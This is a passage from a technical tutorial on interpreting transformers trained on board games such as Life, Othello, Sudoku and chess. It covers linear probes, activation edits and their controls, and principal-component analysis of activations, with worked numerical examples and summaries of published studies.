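The remedy is to test on boards where density stays fixed while the count varies. A researcher can keep the centre cell dead and put exactly eight live cells in every 5×5 block, so that T is always 8 while n ranges from 0 to 8, depending on how many live cells touch the centre. A readout of density is then the same for all these blocks, while a readout of the count changes with n. To rule out n + s, the other likely alternative, the set should also include blocks with a live centre cell.

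Artificial boards can cause errors in the network as well as in the probe. *The Geometry of Logic* tested an ordinary transformer on 500 Life boards that had fewer pairs of adjacent live cells than any board in its training data. The share of boards it predicted perfectly fell from 80.5 to 69.1 percent. If a probe fails on unusual boards, the researcher should check that the network still predicts the next state there. If it doesn't, the network may not be computing n correctly on those boards, and the probe's failure is little evidence of how it represents n on ordinary ones.

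### Reading the state is not following the rules

A probe could recover the whole board from a network's activations even if the network's predictions depend on something else. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for this without looking at activations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations are legal after both. They sampled 30 continuations in which the network gave every move a probability above 1 percent after the first sequence, then checked whether every move was also above 1 percent after the second. If any move was not, the pair counted as a failure.

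Vafa and colleagues applied the test to the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games passed in 98 percent of cases, and the one trained on championship games passed in none. They also let the networks play whole games while replacing some of the networks' moves with other legal ones. When they replaced 10 percent of the moves at random, 97 percent of the first network's games were still valid, compared with 5 percent of the second's.

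The gap is much wider than the one Li and colleagues found with non-linear probes. Part of it may come from the test positions, which were taken from simulated random games like those one network was trained on. The result shows that the championship network doesn't treat equal boards alike in general, but it may do better on positions from tournament play, which are closer to its own training data.

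The same study used a linear probe for street navigation, which makes for a cleaner comparison. The networks learned from turn-by-turn directions for routes through Manhattan, and the probe predicted the current intersection from the last layer. The table gives both scores in percent.

| Training routes | Linear probe for the intersection | Same continuations after two routes to one state |
|---|---|---|
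| None (untrained) | 10 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | 91 | 10 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 92 | 5 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 |

The two columns are compatible because a probe ignores any part of the activations outside its readout directions. Two routes to the same intersection can produce activation vectors that have the same projections onto those directions but differ elsewhere, and the network's output can depend on the difference. The corresponding test in Life is to hold a cell's 3×3 block fixed and change the rest of the board. The cell's predicted next state should never change, but an accurate probe for its neighbour count doesn't guarantee this.

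In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a small sample, and repeated this with many labelings. A network that organises games by board should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on this measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect, and a transformer not pretrained on Othello scored 0.71.

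The pretrained networks tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board, even its wrong boards often had the right set of legal moves. One would expect this from training on legal moves alone. In Life, counts that lead to the same next state are a close parallel. The result doesn't contradict the accurate board probes, since fine-tuning changes the network's weights and probing doesn't. But if probes can read several descriptions of the state from the activations, they can't show which of them the network relies on.

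Probes can also target the rules. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) divided illegal Othello moves into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to trap any opposing disc, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. They took 800 games, replaced one move at a time with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on Othello-GPT's activation vector after layer 5 at that move. The examples in each group differed only in the last token, which removes many possible proxies.

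A probe for legal against illegal moves was 89 percent accurate on new games, with an AUC of 0.94. A second probe, which also identified the kind of violation, was 78 percent accurate, compared with 25 percent for guessing. At the same layer, a linear probe classified 99.4 percent of the squares correctly, so the board was much easier to decode than the legality of the move just played.

The probes did worst on moves onto occupied squares. This is surprising because such a move repeats an earlier token, so it should be the easiest violation to detect from the input. Training may explain the result, because it included only legal games and so gave Othello-GPT no reason to mark a move as illegal. The probes may instead be picking up side effects of an unfamiliar sequence. Testing probes on an untrained network would help show how much of the score depends on training. Cao and colleagues do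 not claim that the network uses these directions.

They also had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predicted probabilities, and 11.5 percent contained an illegal move. Each game had 58 sampled moves, so the error rate was about 0.2 percent per move. The network rarely makes an illegal move, but the board probe's accuracy would not have shown how often it does.

### Transfer between games

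A readout that works only on the kind of data it was trained on could depend on any regularity in that data. It is more convincing if it still works when the rules or the inputs change. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on equal mixtures of two games and fitted a separate set of linear board probes for each game. They compared ordinary Othello with three variants:

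- NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line;
- DelFlank, in which trapped discs disappear and a new disc need only be next to one of the player's own;
- Iago, which keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares.

For Othello and NoMidFlip, the cosine similarity between matching probe directions was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Some of that similarity is expected because the two games give the same labels for most squares. The similarity was about 0.67 for DelFlank, which is a harder test, and 0.03 for Iago, which is no better than chance.

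Chawla and colleagues then looked for the rotation of the activation space that best aligned the two sets of directions at each layer. This raised the similarity to more than 0.90 in most layers for DelFlank and to 0.98 for Iago. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the baseline is 0.68, the similarity that even shuffled probes reached after rotation. Shuffled probes scored this high because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, and the comparison involves only 192 pairs of vectors.

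A further experiment avoids this problem by testing the rotation on new games. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to paired activations from Othello and Iago, then applied it at one layer while the network processed unseen Othello games. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, whichever layer they chose except the last. They also used the probe directions to edit the network's representation of the board, and directions from one game worked nearly as well in the other as that game's own directions. Together these results are much stronger evidence of a shared board representation than two accurate probes would be.

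The same study shows how much a probe's accuracy depends on the test data. The DelFlank probes were highly accurate on random DelFlank games. Some move sequences are legal in both DelFlank and Othello, but beyond the twelfth move they are so rare that the expected number in 20 million random DelFlank games is less than one. On these sequences, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 was only 67 percent accurate, while the Othello probe reached 99 percent. The network apparently represented the Othello board and mostly stopped representing the DelFlank board.

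A transfer test should allow for changes in scale and threshold. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the pretrained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. The probe directions had partly survived, but the raw predictions were so badly scaled that R² fell as low as −58.8. Even after rescaling, R² was only 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

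For a network like Interfere, the natural test is to train a count probe on boards that run under ordinary Life, then apply it with the same weights to boards that run under HighLife. The two rules share the definition of n and differ only in what the counts lead to. Success would rule out a readout tied to one rule's outcomes. The probe could still be reading local density, which correlates with n under any rule, so the boards with a fixed T are still necessary.

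### What a failed probe shows

A low score is just as easy to overinterpret. In Othello and Sudoku models, linear probes did badly with one set of labels but succeeded on the same activations with another.

Sometimes a probe needs activations from more than one token position. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict which answer the language model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe on individual activation vectors reached 31.9 percent at its best layer, only slightly better than chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines their vectors, reached 88.0 percent. With random labels it fell to 28.2 percent, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain the score. The model's expected answer is probably present at only some tokens.

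A network that always predicts the next state of dead cells correctly must distinguish two live neighbours from three somewhere on the way to its output. If a probe fails to find that distinction, the researcher has looked in the wrong place or for the wrong form of representation. But a network trained only on ordinary Life can discard the difference between five and six live neighbours without making a mistake. To claim that it has done so, a researcher needs both linear and non-linear probes to fail at every layer and at every position that could hold the count.

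### Reasons to expect linear codes

There is also a theoretical case that transformers should favour linear codes. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, start from the fact that important parts of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps. These maps include the matrix that turns the final activation vector into token scores and the pair of matrices that determines what an attention head copies from one position to another.

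Suppose such a map W delivers a feature f, so that some weighted sum of its outputs depends only on the value of f:

φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Setting w = Wᵀφ turns the left side into w · h(c). The vectors h(c) for all contexts with the same value of f then have the same projection onto w, so one fixed direction is enough to read the feature in every context.

The proof is sound, but it assumes most of its conclusion. The equation presupposes a linear readout of f, so we cannot use the theorem to determine which features have one. The assumption is safe for the network's final prediction. A Life network predicts "alive" when (w₁ − w₀) · h is positive, where h is the final normalised activation vector and w₁ and w₀ are the output weights for the two tokens. If the network is right about 99.9 percent of cells, w₁ − w₀ is a linear probe for the next state with 99.9 percent accuracy.

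The neighbour count has no such guarantee. An MLP also begins with a linear map, but the non-linear function that follows lets it use counts that lie on a curve or compute an XOR. Attention compares pairs of activation vectors to determine which positions to read from, and Saurez and colleagues say their argument may not apply to features used this way.

The paper tested the argument by replacing the linear output map with an MLP. A two-layer transformer with this change learned division modulo 97 to about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the activations fed to the MLP reached only about 20 percent. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a non-linear output map allows representations that a linear probe misses, but doesn't force the network to use them. The experiment is also another example of a probe failing even though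 the activations contained the answer.

Saurez and colleagues also argue that a language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so its tokens have to share directions, and directions for common features are an efficient way to do this. This argument doesn't apply to small board-game networks. Othello-GPT has 61 tokens and 512 dimensions, and a Life network needs only two tokens for its cells and a few for markers.

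Lee and colleagues find, more generally, that the main theoretical results on linear representation apply to the last layer, just before the output map, while researchers usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. There is no settled explanation for this mismatch. A linear code is a sensible first guess for an intermediate quantity such as n, but none of these theorems implies that a probe will find one.

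## Testing whether the network uses the direction

An intervention tests whether a network uses what a probe finds. A researcher changes the activation vector partway through a run so that it corresponds to a different board, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output suits the new board.

### Editing one feature

Let u be the unit direction for the feature, h the activation vector at the chosen layer and position, and t the projection that h would have on the new board. The edited vector is

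h′ = h + (t − u·h)u

The component along u now has the new value, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. In the earlier three-number example, setting t to the live cell's projection of 2.0 turns the dead cell's vector (0.2, −1.4, −1) into the live cell's vector (2, 1, −1). In practice, t comes from a run on the other board, or from an average over boards where the feature has the desired value. A common shortcut adds αu with the same strength α every time, which overshoots on some boards and falls short on others.

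Adding up separate corrections for several directions gives the exact edit only if the directions are at right angles. If three unit directions have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.2 and each projection should rise by 1, adding all three corrections raises each projection by 1.4. If the columns of the matrix U are the directions and the vector t contains the desired projections, the exact edit is h′ = h + U(UᵀU)⁻¹(t − Uᵀh).

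The rules of the game determine how an edit should change the output. In Life, changing a dead cell to alive should flip its prediction only when it has two live neighbours, as 29.6 percent of dead cells do on the random boards used earlier. Another 45 percent of dead cells should still be predicted dead after the edit, so an edit that just pushes the output towards "alive" will produce errors on them. An edit at the cell's own token, before attention has collected the neighbours' states, should also raise the live-neighbour counts of the eight cells around it.

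The usual control is to edit with a random vector of the same length. This is a lenient test, because a random unit vector in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given direction. Using the direction for another cell's state is a stricter test, since the network is more likely to respond to it. The edit should also leave the outputs of probes for unrelated features unchanged.

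### Edits in Othello

Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT with their non-linear probes. These have no single direction for a disc's colour, so the edit used gradient descent, repeating the step

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

where L is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the board with one disc changed. They edited the last token's activation vector after layer 4 and after every later layer. Nanda and colleagues replaced the whole procedure with vector addition, using the directions of their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty".

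Both studies scored the result the same way. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves left out, so every wrong prediction counted twice.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
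| Li and colleagues: the same, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: the same, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: subtract the "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

An average of 0.10 errors means one wrong move in about 20 positions, compared with more than one per position without the edit. A random disturbance could hardly match the edited board's legal moves so closely. The unreachable boards are the strongest evidence, because no sequence of legal moves leads to them and the network can't have seen them in training. The "flipped" edit is less convincing, because it left more than a quarter of the errors and some of its effect may come from overlap with the "mine" and "yours" directions.

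### Which layers, and when in the game

A single edit may not last. In one example from Li and colleagues, the probe detected the new colour right after the edit but the original colour one layer later, because attention was still bringing in information from earlier, unedited tokens. Repeating the edit at later layers stopped the reversal. Starting too early also worked badly, because the network had not yet formed a reliable representation of the board, and starting too late left too few layers to compute new moves. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit a sufficient number of layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers persists, or that later layers partly reverse the edit.

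*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* edited the network's activations one layer at a time. It took two possible moves, A and B, from the same position, edited the activations after B to represent the board after A, and compared the resulting output with the network's unedited output after A. Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect at the last two layers, although the probes were close to their most accurate there.

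This is expected at the end of the network, because only the output matrix remains after the last layer, and a linear map can't in general work out the legal moves from a board. The same reasoning applies to the paper's one-layer network, in which probes could read the board but edits had no effect. An edit made after the only layer can't test whether the network used the board within that layer, so the result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that this network doesn't use the board. A network with four layers and one attention head responded to edits much like the eight-layer one.

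The weak effect late in the game is harder to explain, since the vector additions still worked after move 30. Editing many layers instead of one may account for the difference. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. The network may therefore have a shortcut that doesn't need the full board, as well as the computation that does.

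### Edits in Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow edited three directions at once. In each of 300 puzzles, they took the network's first move after the clues, such as a 7 in some empty cell. They then set the components for "7 is present" in that cell's row, column and box to the values they had one step later, after the move. The move is illegal on the edited board, so the network should abandon it.

At layer 4, the move's average score before conversion to a probability fell from 16.8 to −7.9. The top prediction changed in at least 99 percent of cases at layers 3 and 4, and the new prediction was a valid move in 76 percent of cases at layer 3 and 73 percent at layer 4.

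These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because edits at the three earliest layers tested, where the probes were much less accurate, also changed the top prediction in 95 to 99 percent of cases, and the new move was valid in 69 to 72 percent. The drop in the original move's score separates the layers better, at 9 to 15 for those early layers and 24 to 25 for layers 3 and 4. Edits with random vectors of the same length would show how much of these effects any disturbance of that size causes. Kniazev and Fijalkow also judged validity on the original board, so another 7 in the same row could count as valid even though the edited board forbids it.

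Their tests of individual components had better controls. One attention head specialised in columns 4 to 6. When they replaced its output with its average over many puzzles, the scores for repeating a digit in those columns rose by 1.43, while scores for a comparable group of cells fell by 0.17. They also found neurons in the last layer that activate when one particular cell has a single candidate left. Replacing such a neuron's output with its average lowered the correct digit's score by 11.4 in that cell and raised it by 0.66 in another cell with a single candidate.

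### Edits in chess

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried to remove the piece that a 12-layer chess network was about to move. They subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, so with u as the unit direction the edit was

h′ = h − η‖LayerNorm(h)‖u

This sets the edit's length to a fixed multiple η of the normalised activation vector's length. They chose η = 0.5. Smaller values had little effect, and values well above 5 produced nonsense.

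In nearly 500,000 trials, random vectors of the same length left the top prediction unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent for the probe's direction. After an edit using the probe's direction, the network gave 88.8 percent of its probability to moves that would be legal if the piece were gone, up from 41 percent without any edit.

This doesn't show that the network recalculated its moves for a new board. Before the edit, nearly all the probability was on legal moves, and about 59 percent of that was on moves that would become illegal once the piece was removed. If the edit had only blocked those moves and kept the others in the same proportions, the score would have been about 99 percent. A better test would look at moves that become legal because the piece is gone, such as a rook passing through the vacated square.

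Edits worked best at layers 3 to 7, while probe accuracy peaked at layers 7 and 8. Davis and colleagues also built probes from sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. Their abstract gives a 41 percent success rate for edits with these probes, which is about what the network scores with no edit.

### Why a good readout can be a poor direction to push along

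In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin describes an edit that changed the disc in the corner A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. But the probes' reading of the neighbouring disc on B2 also changed, and the network gave a low probability to a legal move on B4. The probes' directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, either because the network's own directions overlap or because the probes had learned to use B2 as a clue to A1.

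A probe's direction can be wrong for an edit even when its readings are perfect. Suppose two activations are

h₁ = s + d, h₂ = d

where s is the cell's state and d is the local density of live cells. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same equations for two brain sensors, with d as a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The best probe is h₁ − h₂, which equals s exactly, so the readout direction is (1, −1). But when s changes and d doesn't, only h₁ moves, so the encoding direction is (1, 0).

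Adding (0.5, −0.5) to the activation vector moves it along the probe's direction and raises the probe's reading by 1. The network would produce the same vector if s rose by 1 and d fell by 0.5. The probe's reading changes as intended, but the later layers also receive the wrong density. Adding (1, 0) instead raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged.

The covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, connects the two directions. For a probe with weights w,

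a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

is the direction in which the activations move, on average, as the probe's reading rises. If s and d are uncorrelated and s has variance v, then Σw = (v, 0) and wᵀΣw = v, which gives (1, 0) as it should. For several probes at once, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives Haufe's formula as A = ΣWS⁻¹, where W holds the weights and S is the covariance matrix of the probes' readings.

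In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first coordinate, but the best classifier gives the second coordinate twice as much weight because the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The formula turns the weights (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0), the direction in which the classes differ.

The calculated direction still includes anything that tends to vary with the feature. Live cells cluster on evolved Life boards, so the direction for "alive" would contain some of the direction for density. A researcher can avoid this by running each board twice, changing one cell between runs, and averaging the differences between the activation vectors. This isn't possible in Othello, because a disc can't change colour unless the moves change too.

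Baldwin ran into this problem with an artificial feature. In the training games for a second Othello network, each player favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99 percent accuracy, but probes on a network trained on games without such players also reached 93 percent, because the preference can be inferred from the discs on the board. Pushing along the probe's direction disturbed the network's representation of the board and never fully removed its original preference. A stronger push made the network assign similar probabilities to legal and illegal moves.

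### Equal accuracy, different directions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a similar problem in a language model that answered medical exam questions. Liu sorted the model's wrong answers into three kinds of error and compared two methods of telling them apart. The method using probe weights classified 51.2 percent of the errors correctly, and the one using differences between average activation vectors classified 51.5 percent correctly, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Despite their similar accuracy, the two methods produced quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.23 to 0.54.

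Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 versions of a fixed linear edit, some using probe weights and others differences of averages. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions, although the edits changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers in the conditions where Liu counted changes. A known direction for refusing requests had its expected effect, so the code was working.

One of the three kinds, "overthinking", covered wrong answers to questions that the model usually got right. Removing its direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. About 88 percent of the overthinking direction was shared with a general difference between right and wrong answers, so the edits may have disturbed the reasoning they were meant to fix. A learned non-linear edit raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

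The failure may not apply to board facts. The overthinking probe was 71.6 percent accurate, only five percentage points better than always giving the more common answer. Overthinking is also a label for a pattern of results, and the model may never compute it. The study still shows that a probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to choose which direction to push along.

### When an edit fails

The network may use a feature even if an edit leaves the output unchanged. The edit may be too weak, in the wrong layer or along a poor direction, or attention may restore the old value from other positions.

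Suppose two Life boards differ in only one cell, and an edit along a learned direction doesn't change the output. Copying the whole activation vector from a run on the other board helps to narrow down why. If the copy doesn't change the output either, the layer and position are probably the wrong place to look. If the copy does change it, the output depends on something in the vector that the edit missed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this kind of copying as the reference for edits along learned directions because it involves no training.

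### When an edit succeeds for the wrong reason

Editing along one direction can also have a larger effect than copying the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular components add up to the effect of the whole change. In the example above, suppose the output is h₁ − h₂ and s rises by 1. The whole vector moves by (1, 0), which raises the output by 1. Copying only the component along (3, −1)/√10 raises the output by 1.2, and copying only the component along (1, 3)/√10 lowers it by 0.2. The larger effect doesn't make (3, −1) a better direction for s.

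Methods that choose a direction for its effect on the output are more likely to find such cases. In one small language model, a direction trained this way just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole vector. Probes are fitted to the activations alone, so they aren't chosen for their effect on the output, but copying the whole vector is still a useful check on the size of their effects.

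An edit may even act through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with three hidden units. For an input x, the first unit equals x but has no connection to the output. The second always equals 0 and has an output weight of 2. The third equals x and has an output weight of 1. The output is therefore x, and only the third unit contributes to it.

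Copying the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run where the input is larger by 1 adds 0.5 to each of the first two units. The second unit's weight turns its 0.5 into a change of 1 in the output, the same change that the larger input would cause. The edit therefore passes the test, although the network never uses either unit to compute its output. It passes because the direction combines the first unit, which contains the information about the input, with the second, which is normally inactive but would affect the output if it were active.

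To detect this, the paper splits the direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, then repeats the edit with only the first part. In the example, that part is the second unit, which equals 0 for every input, so copying it changes nothing and the effect disappears. If the effect had remained, it would have been evidence against a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that researchers dispute the diagnosis in one published case.

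A probe trained with a weight penalty gives no weight to a unit that never varies, so it can't produce this exact example. But it can give a large weight to a unit that varies only a little. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, the coordinate with twice the weight had less than a sixth of the other's noise variance. Moving the activations along those weights changes that coordinate most, possibly pushing it well outside its normal range. In a Life network, this is easy to check by comparing the edited activations with those from a few thousand ordinary boards.

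## Running PCA on activations and naming the components

Principal-component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activation vectors vary most. The researcher then has to work out which features, if any, those directions track, whereas probes and edits test features the researcher has already chosen.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer and a set of token positions, run the boards through the network, and stack the N activation vectors as the rows of a matrix with 512 columns.
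2. Compute the average activation vector μ and subtract it from every row to get H. Without this step, the first direction could simply point from the origin towards μ, which is the same for every board.
3. Form the covariance matrix Σ = HᵀH/(N − 1). Its diagonal holds the variance of each of the 512 entries, and the other cells hold their covariances.
4. Find the unit vectors v and numbers λ for which Σv = λv. These are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. There are 512 pairs, with the eigenvectors at right angles to one another.
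5. Sort the pairs by eigenvalue, largest first. The first eigenvector is the first principal component (PC1), the next is PC2, and so on.

The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the activations along component k, so component k accounts for a fraction λₖ/Σλ of the total variance. An activation vector h has the score zₖ = vₖ·(h − μ) on component k. The sign of a component is arbitrary, because −v satisfies the same eigenvector equation as v.

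*Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* summarises how widely the variance is spread with a single number, the effective dimensionality (Σλ)²/Σλ². It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 512 if the variance is equal along all of them.

### Why live versus dead comes first

Suppose a cell's activation vector is its own embedding plus the average of its eight neighbours' embeddings, which attention writes with equal gain into a subspace orthogonal to the one containing the cell's own embedding. Let D be the squared distance between the embeddings of "alive" and "dead". As before, each cell is alive with probability 0.3, independently of the others.

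Along the direction for the cell's own state, the activation takes one of two values √D apart, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × D = 0.21D. Along the direction for the neighbour count n, the activation moves by √D/8 per live neighbour. The variance of n is 1.68, so the variance along this direction is (1.68/64)D, or about 0.026D.

The state therefore has eight times the variance of the count at any density p, because the two variances are p(1 − p)D and p(1 − p)D/8. The difference arises only because averaging eight independent quantities divides the variance by eight. PC1 separates live cells from dead ones and has 89 percent of the variance. PC2 is the count and has 11 percent, although the update rule needs both the state and the count.

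If the attention head multiplies its output by a gain g, the variance of the count grows by g². Above g = √8, or about 2.83, the order of the two components reverses. At a gain of 3, the count has a variance of 0.236D and becomes PC1. A linear probe without a weight penalty recovers both features perfectly at a gain of 1 or 3, because dividing its weight on the count by three offsets the larger gain.

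### Choices that change the result

The same network can produce quite different components depending on the data. The table shows the results of PCA on the example above, with variances in units of D. The patches are from the earlier evolved board, half with density 0.05 and half with density 0.45.

| Data | State variance | Count variance | Angle from PC1 to the state direction | PC1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
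| Independent cells, density 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.026 | 0° | 89% |
| The same, with a gain of 3 on the count | 0.210 | 0.236 | 90° | 53% |
| Patches of low and high density | 0.188 | 0.058 | 16° | 81% |
| Density varies evenly from 0 to 1 between boards | 0.250 | 0.104 | 24° | 81% |
| Nine averages, one per count | 0 | 0.104 | 90° | 100% |

When live cells cluster, or some boards are denser than others, a cell's neighbours tend to be alive together. The average of their states then varies more and correlates with the cell's own state, so PC1 rotates towards the neighbour count even though the network is the same.

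A Life sequence contains rule bits and markers as well as cells, and running PCA on all of them together may produce components that mainly separate kinds of token. Even a single position can dominate, because in many language models a few tokens, often including the first in the sequence, have activation vectors far longer than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that excluding the first position cut PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Comparing the average vector length at each position would reveal any similar outliers in a Life network.

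A variance share measured at one set of positions may not hold at another. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes an outlier coordinate in Llama-3.1 that held 32 percent of the variance at ordinary text positions. The outlier was absent at the token where the model made its decision.

Position can also dominate without any outliers. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation vector into four parts:

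h = μ + (average effect of the position) + (average effect of the sequence) + remainder

They then compared the size of the strongest direction among the position effects with that of the strongest direction overall. On web text, the ratio of the first to the second averaged 0.84 across GPT-2's layers and 0.14 across Llama 2's. It was 0.66 in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare. The training task may matter too. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) found that leading components tracked the position of image patches in models trained to fill in masked patches, but not in two models trained without masking. Interfere was also trained to fill in masked tokens.

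The remedy is to run PCA at one position, or to subtract each position's average before pooling. Subtracting the averages removes nothing of interest on a board that wraps around, but on an 8×8 board with edges it removes 16 percent of the variance of n, because corner and edge cells have fewer neighbours.

The share of variance that PC1 explains can depend heavily on the layer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports this share for small transformers trained on a process with three hidden states. In one setting, it rose from 54 percent after attention to 96 percent just before the output map, while in another it rose only from 46 to 49 percent.

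Some researchers divide each entry by its standard deviation before running PCA, which is equivalent to running PCA on correlations instead of covariances. *Seven confluence principles* points out that the result then doesn't depend on the units of each variable. This helps when variables are measured in different units, such as metres and kilograms, but the 512 entries of an activation vector already share a unit. Standardising also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinate axes, which have no special status in the residual stream. If the space is rotated, ordinary PCA gives the same components, rotated in the same way.

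A more useful check is to divide each whole vector by its length and rerun PCA, which shows whether a component depends mainly on length. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) does this and also correlates the original PC1 with vector length.

Averaging the activations within each class before running PCA removes most of the variation within classes. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to find the curve of character counts. In the Life example, averaging the activations for each value of n cancels the cell's own state, so the count's share of the variance rises from 11 percent to 100 percent. This method works well for seeing the shape of a feature the researcher has already chosen, but it can't show how prominent that feature is in the raw activations.

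### When components mix features

PC1 matched a single feature in the first example because the state and the count were uncorrelated and their variances were far apart. Now take two features encoded along perpendicular directions, with variances of 1.0 and 0.9 and a covariance of 0.1. The angle θ between PC1 and the first feature's direction satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1 / (1.0 − 0.9) = 2

so θ is about 32 degrees. PC1 is 0.85 times the first feature plus 0.53 times the second, although the correlation between them is only 0.105. With the same correlation but variances eight to one, as in the Life example, PC1 would turn by only 2.4 degrees.

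If the two variances are equal and the covariance is zero, the components are undefined, because any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane is equally good, as *Seven confluence principles* notes. Landy (2026), in *A Scale Invariance Property of PCA*, proves that when one variable is gradually rescaled, the eigenvalues generally keep their order instead of crossing. When two eigenvalues nearly meet, their components rapidly swap directions. In the Life example, suppose state and count have a correlation of 0.05. Raising the gain on the count from 2.55 to 3.11 rotates PC1 from 13 to 76 degrees away from the state direction. Two training runs with slightly different gains could therefore have very different first components.

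Components can also mix uncorrelated features. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, "alive" added (1, 0) and "on the border" added (0.6, 0.8). If both features had the same variance, PC1 would lie midway between them, 27 degrees from each, and account for 80 percent of the variance. PCA can't recover both directions, because its components have to be perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists this constraint among the reasons PCA may fit neural activations badly.

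The number of components also need not equal the number of features. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes a case in which many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped signal, each shifted slightly in time. This one signal produces several components, and the later ones resemble its derivatives. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that smooth signals tend to produce wave-like components even when nothing oscillates. If a Life network's position vectors change smoothly across the board, we should expect wave-like components.

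One way to separate features is to vary only one of them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on five hidden processes running side by side, with each token representing a combination of their outputs. To find the directions for one process, they varied its outputs while fixing those of the other four. They subtracted the average activation for each setting of the other four, pooled the results over many settings and ran PCA. After training, the first two components for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for the others.

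In Life, a researcher can vary a cell's eight neighbours and keep the rest of the board fixed. If the network represents only the neighbours' average, nearly all the variance in the activations at that cell's position should lie along one component. If it represents each neighbour separately and with equal strength, the variance should be split about equally among eight components.

### Naming a component

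The usual first step is to plot the scores on PC1 and PC2, with one dot per cell, and colour the dots by each candidate feature in turn. In the Life example, the dots fall on two columns of nine evenly spaced points. Colouring by state separates the columns, and colouring by count separates the rows. Colouring by the next state picks out three of the 18 points.

In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) used such plots on a network that resembles a smaller version of Interfere. It had three layers and activation vectors of width 64, and it filled in masked tokens on boards showing objects against a uniform background. The architecture supplied position separately, so the residual stream didn't need to carry it. The tokens formed three clusters (masked background, visible background and objects) at most of the 12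 points they examined. PC1 seemed to separate background from objects, and PC2 seemed to separate masked from visible tokens. This pattern was reproducible across training runs. Together, the two components explained 38 percent of the variance on average.
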